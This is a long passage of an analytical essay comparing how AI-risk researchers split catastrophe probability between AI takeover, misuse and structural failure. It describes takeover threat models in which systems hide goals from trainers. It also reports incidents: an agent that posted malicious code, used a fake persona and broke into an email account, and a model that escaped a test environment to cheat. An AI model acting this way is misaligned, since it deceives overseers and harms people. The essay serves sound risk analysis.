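One commenter had been using "AI risk" for the whole category and asked what to call it instead, since in Christiano's view most of the 46% did not come from AI. One suggestion in reply was to name it after explosive technological growth. The commenter put the chance of an irreversibly ruined future at 80–90% and had believed Christiano's figure was closer to 20% than to 50%, as anyone who knew only his takeover figure could easily have done.

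Another reader was surprised that the risk of humanity "going crazy" was roughly as large as the risk of takeover, and suggested that it might be a good problem to work on because so few people do. One reply was that this danger comes later, when people will already have had a lot of help from superhuman AI labour, so work done now would probably influence it much less. That is a reason for specialists to focus on takeover even if it is less than half of the risk. It may also help explain why the 15 points have so little reasoning behind them.

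### How much the numbers can bear

Christiano asked readers to treat his percentages as having half a significant figure. Taken literally, that precision separates 10% from 30% but not 20% from 25%. He said he might answer 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, usually without having learned anything in between. Adding 22, 9 and 15 keeps the categories consistent, but takeover's 48% share of the total means only "about half".

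He also said that only one of his guesses, the 15% for takeover by systems that humans build, had much to do with his job. He didn't recommend deferring to that figure, and definitely not to the others, which he had only thought about a bit in passing. About two thirds of the 46% is therefore outside his own field, including all of the risk that might be structural.

Christiano's figures all assume that people will try to prevent disaster. In the comments, he first gave a 50% chance of takeover with no policy effort to avoid it, and 22% with realistic efforts. He then corrected this, saying the 50% covered only systems built by humans, for which his estimate with realistic efforts was 15%. If nobody ever made any effort, and nothing else went wrong first, he thought the chance of an eventual takeover was 80–90%. He warned that "no effort" was hardly a coherent idea, because a company that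 fixes its product so that customers will buy it is making some effort.

He had been answering a commenter who put the chance of takeover, extinction or disempowerment at over 95% if governance failed. The two numbers have different conditions, since the commenter was assuming that whatever people tried would be insufficient, which builds some of the failure into the question. But Christiano thought they also had a real disagreement. He thought companies might solve the problem while making a good product, with modest concern from their staff and leaders. Nobody yet knew whether models would deceive their trainers, whether a model trained to answer easy questions honestly would stay honest on hard ones, or how much intellectual work AI would do before it could take over. He had little sympathy for anyone who felt sure either way.

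He added that someone confident that the problem was real and hard to fix might reasonably double his takeover figures. If takeover were at 44% and the chance of failure in the remaining futures stayed at 31%, the total would be about 61%, and takeover would make up 72% of it rather than about half. Two people could therefore give different splits because they disagree about how hard alignment is, even if they agree about the risk of war or dystopia.

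### What failure looks like

Christiano's thinking behind his takeover figure goes back at least to *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019). The essay begins with the stereotype of a malicious AI that surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. Christiano thought real failure would probably look different, and described it in two parts. An early draft led journalists to conclude that he thought a sudden or violent takeover was fairly unlikely, although the second part describes one.

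The first part is about goals that are easy to measure. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. But no quick test shows how well someone has helped Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the society he wants. Machine learning is better suited to the first kind of task, so it widens the existing gap between the two. In this scenario, companies eventually profit mostly by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Police forces reduce complaints by suppressing them and hiding their own failures. Investors surround themselves with advisers who falsely persuade them that their money is changing the world.

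For a while people notice and choose better measures. Eventually the system becomes too complex for human reasoning to correct, and people hand that job to machines that also learn by trial and error. States that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees something has gone wrong, because people really do get richer for a time and the process looks much like ordinary lobbying. Human intentions end up as one weak influence among many. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper".

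In the second part, training produces systems that seek influence. Developers search through an enormous number of possible policies and keep those that score well. A system that sought influence for its own sake would also score well, because good performance is how it gets more influence. If the developers then favour systems that seem nice, they reward the appearance, whether or not it is accurate. Christiano did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, but found it very plausible that it would do so by default. He saw some hope in developers modifying their systems gradually, because a system may already be roughly doing the right thing before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence.

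Such systems behave well for as long as good behaviour serves them. The danger comes once society could no longer recover if many of them failed together. In his "bang" scenario, a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack sets off the first failures, which make the original shock worse and expose more systems to conditions unlike any in their training. He also described a version without visible destruction, in which military leaders issue an order and find that the machinery does not carry it out.

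Christiano presented both parts as the most important problems if people fail to solve intent alignment, and both end with humans unable to steer the world. They fit the definition of takeover, so they presumably belong to the 22 points. But no single AI causes the first part, which relies on companies, police forces and states that cannot risk slowing down. Another researcher could call it multipolar failure. If some of the 22 points were counted that way, the structural share could exceed the 52% maximum that the other categories allow.

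The two parts are also hard to separate. Christiano saw no clear line between a measure that breaks down completely and a system that was never pursuing the measure, and he expected the sudden failure to develop from the slow one. He still pictured widespread AI in 2023, when he said that the most likely way for people to die "involves we have deployed a lot of A.I. everywhere", rather than a machine that appears without warning (Fortune, 2023).

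He had allowed for an exception in 2019. If AI improved too fast to spread through the economy, the same problems would arise inside an AI laboratory.

### The warnings of 2026

Most of what Christiano has said in 2026 about catastrophe concerns that exception. In September he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its safety committee. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) warns of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. In a footnote, he puts the risk, all things considered, at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years.

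Christiano's argument starts with AI doing all the work of AI researchers. Better algorithms would then provide more and better automated researchers, which would find still better algorithms. He thought full automation could be anywhere from several months to several years away. If the feedback was strong enough, the six months after full automation could bring more algorithmic progress than the previous nine years or so. Developers also train their AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which might teach the agents to seek power and hide what they have done. This is close to the second part of his 2019 essay, but he could now cite incidents.

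He described one of them in Toronto that November, when he gave the Hinton Lectures, an annual series hosted by Geoffrey Hinton. According to Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude had posted malicious code on a public software site during a safety evaluation to complete its task. When a human maintainer got in the way, it created a second persona, posing as a user of the product, to argue that the code was reasonable. It also broke into the maintainer's email.

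Christiano opened the lectures by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) gives his definition of takeover, in which AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge and the American president would have no more hope of stopping them than an ordinary person has of stopping the US military. Christiano found it hard to say what "high" meant, but he put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as rapidly as possible. He hoped the true figure was lower because he hoped governments would slow things down. The coin flip estimate is conditional on rapid development, so it cannot replace the 22% in the 2023 tree.

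He also told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. This means only that an AI accident was more likely to kill them than any other single cause, so the probability could still be below half.

A few days later, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he called the takeover risk over the next year "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. He also gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) states the first estimate more firmly than he did. His 4% from September is also closer, as a ratio, to 10% than to 1%, so he may not have changed his mind by November. Commenters on the September statement thought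 he had softened its tone because he was becoming a director, whereas he gave the interview as a private citizen.

However, his estimate has very probably risen since 2023. The 22% had no date attached and covered nearly all the takeover risk he saw. A 15% chance within three years would leave only 7 points of that for all the years afterwards. Constantin mentions, among Christiano's reasons for alarm, the hundreds of mathematical results that systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month. But in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the basic picture remarkably close to what Christiano might have described in 2016, apart from the timing.

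Takeover and misuse might look the same to the people living through them. In one of the lectures, as Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Christiano said he expects that an AI system resisting control could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals against one another. If a government then tried to shut it down, somebody in the street could not tell whether the trouble came from the AI itself or from the government or a technology company abusing AI.

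Christiano does not appear to have revised the rest of the split. His 2026 statements are about takeover and loss of control, and his estimates of 9% for deaths by other means and 15% for other failures date from April 2023. Those estimates cover the ten years after powerful AI arrives, so they can't simply be added to his new three-year figure. His greater alarm doesn't necessarily mean he now sees takeover as more than half of the risk, because he blamed the other failures on a period of very rapid change, which he now expects to come sooner and move faster.

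## Richard Ngo, Daniel Kokotajlo and others: most of the risk is takeover

On 28 April 2023, Richard Ngo replied to Christiano's estimates with his own. Ngo, who studied machine learning and philosophy and has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, put the chance of an AI takeover at 24%, close to Christiano's 22%. But he put only about a fifth of his total outside takeover, compared with about half for Christiano. That fifth was all misuse, and Ngo had no category for structural failure.

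### Ngo's arithmetic

Ngo asked which would come first, solving alignment or taking over the world. He was very unsure, but he thought alignment was the easier task and gave it a 60% chance of coming first if either happened. He warned that the answer might depend heavily on how companies deploy their systems. He gave misuse a 10% chance of being existentially bad because he expected AI to be very good at producing weapons, though he saw no particularly strong argument for any one kind of misuse. He gave a 33% chance to futures that would not fit his categories.

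| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Set aside futures that fit no category | 33% of everything | 33% unknown |
| Misuse ruins the future | 10% of the remaining 67% | 7% |
| AI takes over before anyone solves alignment | 40% of the remaining 60% | 24% |
| Somebody solves alignment first | 60% of the same 60% | 36% fine |

Ngo's figure for doom is 31%, which combines takeover and misuse, and takeover is 78% of that. He published the inputs and results but not the steps between them, though this order reproduces all his figures. If misuse took 10% of the full 100% instead of 10% of the remaining 67%, takeover would be 23% and doom 33%.

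He thought that many people would go on living reasonable lives in about half of the takeovers he pictured. The other half accounts for 12 percentage points, and adding 7 for misuse gives 19%, which is within his estimate of 15–20% for everyone dying. He noticed that his numbers were close to Christiano's, but he thought this mostly showed how little people can learn from such numbers.

Ngo described how a takeover might come about in an earlier essay on deep learning, which *Threat Model Literature Review* summarises. Training rewards a system on many tasks, so the goals it learns most strongly are those that earn reward on almost all of them. Some are goals people want, such as honesty. Others are tricks, such as sounding persuasive, or generally useful strategies, such as gathering resources and power. Trainers can remove the unwanted goals as long as they can detect them. But once a system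 understands how its trainers check its behaviour, it can hide those goals, and further training then strengthens them. The review praises the account for describing a mechanism, but finds no clear justification for the order in which Ngo expects these things to happen.

### Robust against what?

Ngo briefly explained that he differed from Christiano mainly in being more sceptical of catastrophes other than takeover. He thought "the world is really robust" and that derailing it would take active effort. An AI system that seeks power makes that effort, as does a terrorist with a new pathogen. In Critch's Production Web, nobody does, and each company is only trying to keep up with the others. Critch's argument also depends on robustness, but the robustness of the competition, which continues no matter which company drops out. He and Ngo could therefore agree that the world's course is hard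 to change and still disagree about whether it leads to catastrophe.

Christiano answered that the world seemed reasonably robust against extinction, but not against takeover or other failures that no outer feedback loop would correct. For example, people fight a plague because they can see it killing them, but they may not resist institutions that gradually stop serving them while life remains comfortable. Ngo replied that he agreed with all of this. That is hard to reconcile with his having no category for such failures, unless he thought they were possible but too unlikely to list. Ngo's claim about robustness and the 15 points Christiano gave to the failures Ngo left out are both intuitions with very little argument behind them.

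### The unforeseen third

Ngo called his 33% "Knightian uncertainty", which he had explained a few weeks earlier in *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* (Ngo, 2023). The term covers flaws and gaps in a forecaster's picture of the world that the forecaster can't account for directly. Someone in 1823 trying to guess the fastest-moving science of 2023 could have listed every science they knew of and still missed computer science. Some questions also turn out to be badly framed. Someone who asked a century ago whether humans would be extinct in a thousand years might not know how to classify a world in which everyone had become digital. Part of the 33% therefore covers futures that are neither doomed nor fine in any sense we would recognise today, so it would be wrong to treat all of it as extra risk.

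Some of the futures Ngo couldn't foresee would presumably be bad, though. Doom accounts for 31 of the 67 percentage points he gave to futures he could foresee. If the unforeseen ones were equally dangerous, they would add 15 points and bring the total to 46%, the same as Christiano's. The structural share of that total would be between zero and a third, depending on how many of the 15 points were structural. If every unforeseen future were a structural catastrophe, the share would rise to 52%.

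Ngo's reply does not support the higher figures. He had just read Christiano's list, which included war and permanent dystopia, and said he doubted that part of the estimate, so the 33% was not meant to cover those dangers. However, interactions among a great many AI systems are a likely source of dangers nobody has thought of. Ngo gave no structural category, but that is weaker evidence of his view than an explicit estimate of zero would have been.

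He doesn't appear to have published new percentages since 2023, but in an interview on the podcast Manifold, published between December 2025 and June 2026, he described the most plausible doom scenario he knew. It begins with a political conflict inside one country, such as Republicans against Democrats in the United States, or the Communist Party elite against everyone else in China. To resolve it, people deploy AI systems more and more widely throughout the government. The systems are superhuman at persuasion and hacking and can work on their own for long periods. They end up with practical control over most important policies, which they use to reduce human oversight and push people out of the economy.

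Ngo suspected there might be no particular moment when humanity lost control. He thought the AI systems in charge might be kind but unwilling to trust humans, or might be sadistic. They might kill many people, or let humans live with little power.

This is a takeover by the usual definition, since AI systems end up governing against human wishes. But the cause is a struggle among people, and removing one reckless politician probably wouldn't prevent it. Someone who sorts catastrophes by cause could classify it as a structural failure, and would then interpret Ngo's 24% very differently.

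### Daniel Kokotajlo's 70%

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on forecasting at OpenAI from 2022 until April 2024, then founded the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*. In 2023 he put the probability of doom at 70% and thought people who gave less than about 20% were being very unreasonable. He would not go as high as 90%, because he could imagine a couple of ways things could turn out well and wanted to allow for his own ignorance.

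A commenter remembered Kokotajlo's estimate as 85% a short time before. Kokotajlo explained that Hinton and another AI pioneer, Yoshua Bengio, had gone public with their fears, and that the big laboratories had acknowledged that superintelligence might kill everyone and needed regulation. He thought this made it less likely that companies would deny the danger and governments would believe them until it was too late. He still thought the most likely bad future was one in which governments regulate AI but do not delay dangerous systems significantly.

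Kokotajlo's route to catastrophe relies on ordinary persuasion, hacking, engineering and warfare, and doesn't require speculative technology such as nanotechnology. When a sceptic objected that none of these amounts to doom, he agreed that they don't by themselves, but said that AI systems could use them to gain power, and then use it to cause doom. In his scenario, superintelligent AI systems eventually direct armies of robots, and humans are useless economically, militarily and politically. People could then starve unless the AI systems specifically cared about keeping them alive. He thought the process could take several years, perhaps five.

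The last stage closely resembles the Production Web, in which the economy no longer depends on people and does not keep them alive. Kokotajlo's version counts as takeover because AI systems with their own goals cause this outcome, whereas in Critch's version companies cause it while their AI systems still mostly obey them.

Kokotajlo also explained his 30% chance of avoiding catastrophe, using another researcher's list of developments that might save humanity. About a third of it came from the possibility of finding some simple quality, most likely honesty, that developers could train into AI. The other 20 percentage points or so came from the possibility that people would coordinate not to build the dangerous kinds of AI for several years. So although nearly all the risk he saw was from takeover, he thought cooperation between companies and governments was the most likely way to prevent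 it.

By October 2024, when readers were discussing Critch's forecast, he did not expect that cooperation. He doubted that people would be frightened enough to prevent an intelligence explosion, and he thought the leaders of all the major AI companies were excited about one and "gunning for" it. He said the companies were already putting AI into their own research as fast as they could. One participant questioned this because the companies seemed to have made little effort to automate research with existing models. Another thought they might be waiting for a good enough model.

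In July 2026 Kokotajlo gave 70% again, on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*. Hamamoto (2026), in *Don't misread what the 70% means*, notes that many people took this as the chance of human extinction. According to Hamamoto, the figure is for a very large catastrophe in which AI systems take control, and Kokotajlo said in the interview that extinction was only one possible outcome. If so, the 70% is an estimate for takeover alone. Other catastrophes could add at most 30 points, so takeover would make up at least 70% of his total estimate of catastrophe.

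Two weeks later, in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he ranked the five problems with superintelligence that worried him most. He put loss of control first, and thought it more likely than not under current conditions. Concentration of power came next, followed by a third world war, the loss of nearly all jobs, and misuse by terrorists, criminals and small rogue states. He gave no separate percentages for them.

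Three of the five belong wholly or partly under structural failure. A world war could start because one country was about to obtain superintelligence and others feared what would follow. Kokotajlo imagines Vladimir Putin worrying that AI might soon invent a counter to Russia's nuclear weapons while American companies take all of Russia's jobs. Mass unemployment could be dangerous because governments would have less reason to care about citizens who contributed nothing to the economy or the army. Concentration of power counts as misuse when people seize power deliberately, but a few companies could also gain it just by winning the competition.

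In an earlier interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo pictured about ten AI minds deciding almost everything, rather than a crowd of independent systems. One to five companies would each run a million copies of their one to three smartest models. The values of those few minds would therefore matter much more than the interactions between millions of separate systems. He said nobody currently chooses those values, because nobody has solved alignment.

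One piece of evidence for Kokotajlo's ranking is an incident in which an OpenAI model, during a hacking test, broke out of its test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face, to look for the answers. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that each part of this had happened before, since earlier models had cheated on tests and had broken out of test environments when told to. The model was apparently only trying to get a high score, but he expects future systems with longer tasks to misbehave in more ambitious ways. The incident is good evidence that developers can't reliably contain their systems, but much weaker evidence that those systems will want to take over.

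### What an agreement would change

Kokotajlo's team has proposed a verified deal between the United States and China, called Plan A, that would delay superintelligence until about 2040. The team puts the chance of something like it happening at 5–20%. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15%.

Together, these figures give a rough idea of how much Kokotajlo thinks depends on coordination. If his 70% is an average over futures with and without a deal, and he means much the same by catastrophe in both estimates, then the risk without a deal is between 73% and 84%, and an agreement would remove about four fifths of it. He doesn't expect companies to slow down voluntarily, because if one stopped the others would carry on. By Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test of whether a change in one person's behaviour would reduce the danger, this is largely a structural problem,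 even though he classifies the result as takeover.

### Yudkowsky and Soares

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, attribute almost all of the risk to takeover. Their thesis is the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where "it" means superintelligence built with anything like present methods. They argue that developers don't understand what goes on inside the AI systems they train, and so can't choose what goals the systems will end up with. They think a superintelligence would almost certainly have goals that living humans only get in the way of, and that humanity would lose any fight with it.

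On this view, misuse of superintelligence is hardly a separate risk, because a dictator who built one would die along with everybody else. Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that having many superintelligences would not help either, because twenty of them with different goals would cooperate with one another and leave humanity out. Critch's main scenario assumes AI systems that largely obey their users for years after becoming very capable, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't think anyone knows how to build such systems.

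The book makes a conditional claim and does not divide a total between risks. In 2023, a commenter on Ngo's post gave Yudkowsky's estimate as over 90%, which would leave less than 10% for all other dangers and survival combined.

Ngo had debated Yudkowsky and thought such numbers made the discussion less productive. People who believe nobody can predict the future that well respond to the confidence rather than the reasons for it. He suggested saying "I see vanishingly few plausible paths by which we survive", a claim listeners can examine regardless of their views on forecasting. On Manifold he went further, saying he suspected Yudkowsky reasons too much as if he already had every hypothesis, when the hard part is thinking of the right one. Ngo's 33% is an attempt to allow for that difficulty.

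One commenter on *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* answered this well: doubt about your model should reassure you only if the view you fall back on is less pessimistic, and the commenter's own was not. Another was more pessimistic because they found it hard to predict when and how anyone would build human-level AI, and thought this would make it difficult to align. So uncertainty alone doesn't show that Yudkowsky's overall estimate is too high. It is a better objection to how he divides that estimate, because even if humanity is very likely to die, it doesn't follow that anyone can be over 90% sure how.

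### An estimate that covers only takeover

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's widely cited estimate of 5% covers only takeover, though it could be mistaken for an even more lopsided split. His 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, breaks the argument for takeover into six claims. The first is that people will be able to build, at a feasible cost, highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how gaining power would affect the world. The second is that developers will have strong incentives to build them, and the third is that safe versions will be much harder to make than dangerous but attractive ones. The fourth is that some of these systems will seek power in ways that do more than a trillion dollars of damage. The fifth is that this will grow until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered, and the sixth is that the result will be an existential catastrophe.

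Each probability assumes that the earlier claims are true, so multiplying them gives the chance that all six hold by 2070. Carlsmith gave the first claim 65%, so the other five together come to about 8%. According to *Threat Model Literature Review*, he would have added a couple of percentage points for takeovers that violate one of his assumptions. The review also suggests that a long chain of claims may lower the estimate, because people seldom give any claim close to 100%. By May 2022, Carlsmith had raised his estimate to more than 10%.

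Carlsmith was not estimating the risk from misuse, war or slow decline, so neither figure shows how likely he thought those were. Takeover's share of the total risk would be half if he also gave 10% to everything else, and about 91% if he gave everything else 1%.

### Does takeover come first?

Kokotajlo's short timelines are one argument for assigning only a small share of the risk to structural causes. His median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, and he expects superintelligence soon afterwards. In Critch's forecast, industrial dehumanization, in which the economy slowly stops serving people, kills the last people between 2040 and 2050. An AI takeover around 2030 would come before that process could run its course.

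The best reply is that an early takeover prevents later disasters only in the futures where it occurs. Plan A is meant to prevent an early takeover, and if it works, slower dangers will have a decade or more to develop. In the scenario 80,000 Hours discussed with Kokotajlo, only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37, and the economy may double in size every year. This is the world Critch worries about. Kokotajlo's plan includes a citizens' dividend to replace wages, and it spreads AI across many companies and countries so that no small group can rule. Those measures might be enough, but governments would have to maintain them after most people had stopped contributing to the economy. Kokotajlo doesn't say how much of his 15% comes from the possibility that governments would fail to do so.

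Kokotajlo thinks an early takeover is likely, so timing is a good reason for him to give takeover most of his total risk estimate. This argument would not persuade someone who thinks developers will probably keep control of the first superintelligent systems.

### Would aligned AI solve coordination?

Ngo's 36% for "fine" includes every future in which somebody solves alignment before AI can take over. He doesn't spell out why, but this makes sense if aligned AI would also help people avoid the remaining dangers, as Kosoy and Shulman had argued against Critch. Kokotajlo similarly thinks a billion honest AI systems, each as able as a human researcher and thinking a hundred times as fast, could plausibly solve the rest of the alignment problem in a few years. They might be just as useful for designing treaties and checking that countries keep them.

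But an aligned system helps whoever controls it, and they may not want what everyone else wants. Kokotajlo himself worries about this. According to Hamamoto, he thinks a tiny group could easily become oligarchs, and Hamamoto adds that this could happen even if AI followed instructions perfectly. The system's advice may also be biased. Kokotajlo cites an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude was more likely to recommend a better-paid job over one the user was more passionate about if the better-paid job was at Anthropic rather than OpenAI. He said the difference was not huge, but a small bias could matter if millions of voters or officials relied on the same adviser.

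Good advice might not prevent a war either. In Kokotajlo's example, Putin's fear of losing his nuclear deterrent might be entirely justified, and an honest adviser would tell him so. An agreement that protected both sides might still be possible, and AI could help find it, but the country about to get superintelligence would have to give up some of its advantage.

These objections make it hard to defend counting every future with solved alignment as fine. But they don't all raise the structural share, because a deliberate seizure of power by the people who control obedient AI is misuse. If 6 of Ngo's 36 points went to futures that end in a war nobody wanted or a slow economic decline, his total would rise from 31 to 37 points. The structural share would then rise from zero to 16%, with takeover still at about 65%.

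## Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and the case for gradual disempowerment

In the 2023 thread where Kokotajlo defended his 70% estimate, another commenter put doom at roughly 20–30%. The commenter appears to be Jan Kulveit, who leads the Alignment of Complex Systems research group in Prague. He thought most of the risk came from people "not being able to deal with complex systems of many AIs" and from the economy decoupling from humans. He expected that developers would, by default, solve intent alignment well enough to prevent a takeover by any single system.

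"Most" means more than half, so at least 10 to 15 percentage points of his total were structural. The total assumed a serious attempt to avoid disaster, and with only small efforts he would have expected doom to prevail. He also gave some weight to four hopeful possibilities. Researchers might find a fairly short description of something like "harmony and kindness" that works as a goal for AI. Very different minds might converge on enough of morality. AI might help people coordinate, perhaps only after a costly warning. And developers might use AI labour to expand alignment research enormously. Kokotajlo based his own hopes only on a simple goal and on coordination, and said that convergent morality sounded like wishful thinking.

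Kokotajlo had called estimates below about 20% very unreasonable. Somebody in the thread replied that 20% and 70% are closer than they look, because what matters is how much evidence it takes to move between them. A 20% chance means odds of 1 to 4, and a 70% chance means odds of 7 to 3, so moving from one to the other takes evidence about nine times as likely in a doomed world as in a safe one. Moving from 90% to 99% takes evidence eleven times as likely. Two careful people could therefore easily differ this much on the total, but it is harder to explain their disagreement about which catastrophe to expect in the same way.

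### Why institutions might stop serving people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and four co-authors, January 2025) sets out the full argument that humans could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state even if AI improves slowly and no AI plots to take it. People control these systems partly through explicit means, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly, less obviously, because the systems can't run without them. Companies need workers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials willing to carry out orders. If AI does these jobs better and more cheaply, that need disappears, and the explicit controls then weaken too.

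David Duvenaud, a co-author, is a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who used to lead a team at Anthropic that tested models for dangerous behaviour. In an August 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he went through the steps, beginning with jobs. Economists often object that there is always some wage at which hiring a person makes sense. Duvenaud replied that people are also a nuisance to employ. Businesses wouldn't want to hire 12-year-olds even at a dollar an hour, and they may eventually see adults the same way compared with machines. He argued that once a machine operates more safely than any human surgeon, a hospital that cares about people will use the machine.

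Duvenaud argues that Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because free, educated people made those states richer and stronger. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said, and even North Korea has to feed its farmers and soldiers. Citizens without jobs would depend on payments from the state, and the only way to get ahead would be to campaign for a bigger payment. He thinks that if 30% or 40% of the population had time to do this, governments would restrict protest to survive, and they would no longer need to leave people free to go to work.

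Culture is the least familiar part of the argument, and Duvenaud credits it mainly to Kulveit. Customs that harmed a group used to disappear along with the group. Duvenaud's extreme example is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that rejected violence and sex. AI systems that talk mostly to one another could spread ideas that harm humans, and those ideas would survive even if humans did badly.

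Each of these losses makes the others harder to reverse. For example, a government might protect jobs by law, but companies that profit from automation would spend some of their growing wealth on changing the law and public opinion, and those changes would make them richer still.

Duvenaud thinks life could be very comfortable for a long time. He expects goods and services to become cheap, and imagines people enjoying luxury apartments while the machine economy grows around them. In his account, the frightening phase begins when growth makes a basic resource scarce, perhaps land or energy. A small community living on an acre might then seem "criminally decadent" if the same resources could support millions of digital beings. He pointed out that people already defend property taxes for pushing older owners out of houses bigger than they need.

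The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that the Earth is a negligible part of the resources in the solar system, so the machines would give up very little by leaving humans a generous share of it. Duvenaud asked who could promise that. He compared humans to monkeys in a forest beside a growing city. A single government might protect the forest, but without one, somebody living next to the last patch of trees will always want to build on it. He concluded that the only stable good futures probably involve strong global coordination, which could itself lock in something terrible.

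Critch's industrial dehumanization scenario ends similarly, but he relies mostly on competition between companies and expects everyone to be dead by 2050. Kulveit and colleagues give culture and the state as much attention as the economy. Their conclusion requires only that humans permanently lose influence, though they think extinction could plausibly follow.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual accounts like this one assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose influence. This is a strong assumption, because voters who are losing their jobs might stop the process while they still have the power to. Duvenaud expects voters to try, by repeatedly electing politicians who promise to protect human work, but he thinks those politicians will find no workable way to slow automation.

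### What Duvenaud's 70–80% counts

The paper calls the risk substantial, and the percentages come from what its authors have said elsewhere. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Duvenaud put the chance of doom by 2100 at 70–80%. By doom he meant a world in which he could see that almost everything he valued had been destroyed, even if people were not literally dead. For instance, they might have been forced to become digital copies so poor that nobody ever runs them.

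Duvenaud gave only the total, although Wiblin had asked him to divide it between acute and gradual disempowerment. The future he considers most likely would be hard to classify, because gradual disempowerment goes on for a while, perhaps until AI runs much of the military, and then alignment fails or somebody stages a coup. Critch counts any extinction involving a loss-of-control event under loss of control, and by that rule much of Duvenaud's total would be takeover. A coup by humans would be misuse. Somebody sorting catastrophes by underlying cause could put both outcomes under structural failure, because people had already lost control of the state. One of Duvenaud's co-authors said in a forum discussion that a good part of their interest in gradual disempowerment came from thinking it makes takeover more likely.

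Duvenaud helped write the best-known paper on gradual disempowerment, but he still worried a great deal about ordinary loss of control and said research on it was massively underfunded. His high total estimate therefore doesn't imply that he assigns a high share of it to structural causes.

Duvenaud's total also depends on a moral judgement. He thinks competition will probably replace humanity with something fitter that cares about growth. He allowed that these successors might have wonderful lives, but he would still call the outcome doom if his family and most of humanity died. If he counted flourishing competition as a good outcome, his estimate would fall to 5–10%, the probability he gives to a stable world power locking in the wrong values. So 86–94% of his doom estimate comes from futures that someone with different values might welcome. The moral judgement affects his estimate much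 more than any of the disagreements about categories do.

Duvenaud was also unsure whether competition would continue. Wiblin expected one group to take over or the main powers to agree to divide up the universe, either of which would end it. Duvenaud answered that every empire so far has failed to make its values permanent, but he called his intuitions very weak and said nobody should take his answer too seriously.

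A few months earlier, an episode of the podcast Doom Debates had a higher number in its title, *Top AI Professor Has 85% P(Doom)* (2025). The title doesn't define doom or give a date for it, so the lower figure in August isn't evidence that Duvenaud had become more hopeful.

One reader of the paper gave a probability of about 40% to gradual disempowerment, extreme concentration of power and the loss of democracy combined, and about 10% to a direct takeover by scheming AI after developers had taken precautions. If the two categories don't overlap and are the only catastrophes counted, the first makes up 80% of the total risk. But it includes dictators who seize power deliberately, so the share from structural causes could be well below 80%.

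### Would good advice be enough?

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, raised the most important objection soon after the paper appeared. He doubted that humanity could lose control this way if developers solved intent alignment and aligned systems cost little more than unaligned ones. Kosoy and Christiano had said much the same to Critch in 2021. Greenblatt admitted he hadn't read the paper in detail, but Duvenaud welcomed the comment and agreed that the paper didn't directly address an obvious problem.

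In Greenblatt's version, people with honest and capable AI advisers would ask where a new way of running a company or country was likely to lead, and would choose something else if the answer was that every human would lose power. Shareholders, directors and officials want to keep their own power, and he thought this selfish motive would be enough for at least some humans to stay in charge, even if they didn't cooperate or care about anyone else. They could let AI make all the decisions, as long as they still chose how to spend the profits. He considered it much more plausible that a few people would use AI to seize power from everyone else.

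Keeping people alive might also be cheap. A participant in the same discussion put the cost of feeding everyone at about 1% of the world's output, a share that would shrink as AI grew the economy. Another replied that living as comfortably as people do today costs far more than food, and that a company that paid to support its humans would lose investors to one that didn't. Individual companies would face that problem, but a tax on all of them would remove the disadvantage if governments could enforce it.

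Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that good advice was the biggest reason for hope, but he worries that people can see a disaster coming and still fail to prevent it, as many did before the First World War. He thinks humanity may be fine if coordination is easy, but that if it is hard, people might knowingly let the disaster happen. He imagines several small states in an arms race, each with a superhuman AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the arms race. Or they might rush to make binding threats before their rivals do, while states with weaker diplomats refuse any complicated deal for fear that it would eventually leave them powerless.

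Duvenaud sees the question as whether such problems get easier or harder when everybody becomes smarter together, and he said he was not certain. Nobody has tested this with systems as capable as the ones he has in mind. But Greenblatt's argument does not depend on having an answer for every problem, because it relies on people protecting their own positions. It would fail only if competition were so intense that even the winners lost control.

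People may also lack AI advisers that are on their side. Governments have good reasons to stop AI from helping anyone build a bomb, and Duvenaud expects them to extend the restrictions to help with organising an effective protest. Officials would have systems that did whatever they asked, while everyone else would have what he called "hobbled civilian versions". One of his co-authors imagined a polite assistant that confirms its user is losing power and explains that only a massive reform of government would help. It then says it can't legally advise on that and offers mental health tips instead.

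This is a persuasive account of how most people could lose their influence, but the officials in it remain in control. It therefore supports Greenblatt's view that the more likely danger is a small group of humans with too much power.

### Could the people at the top lose control too?

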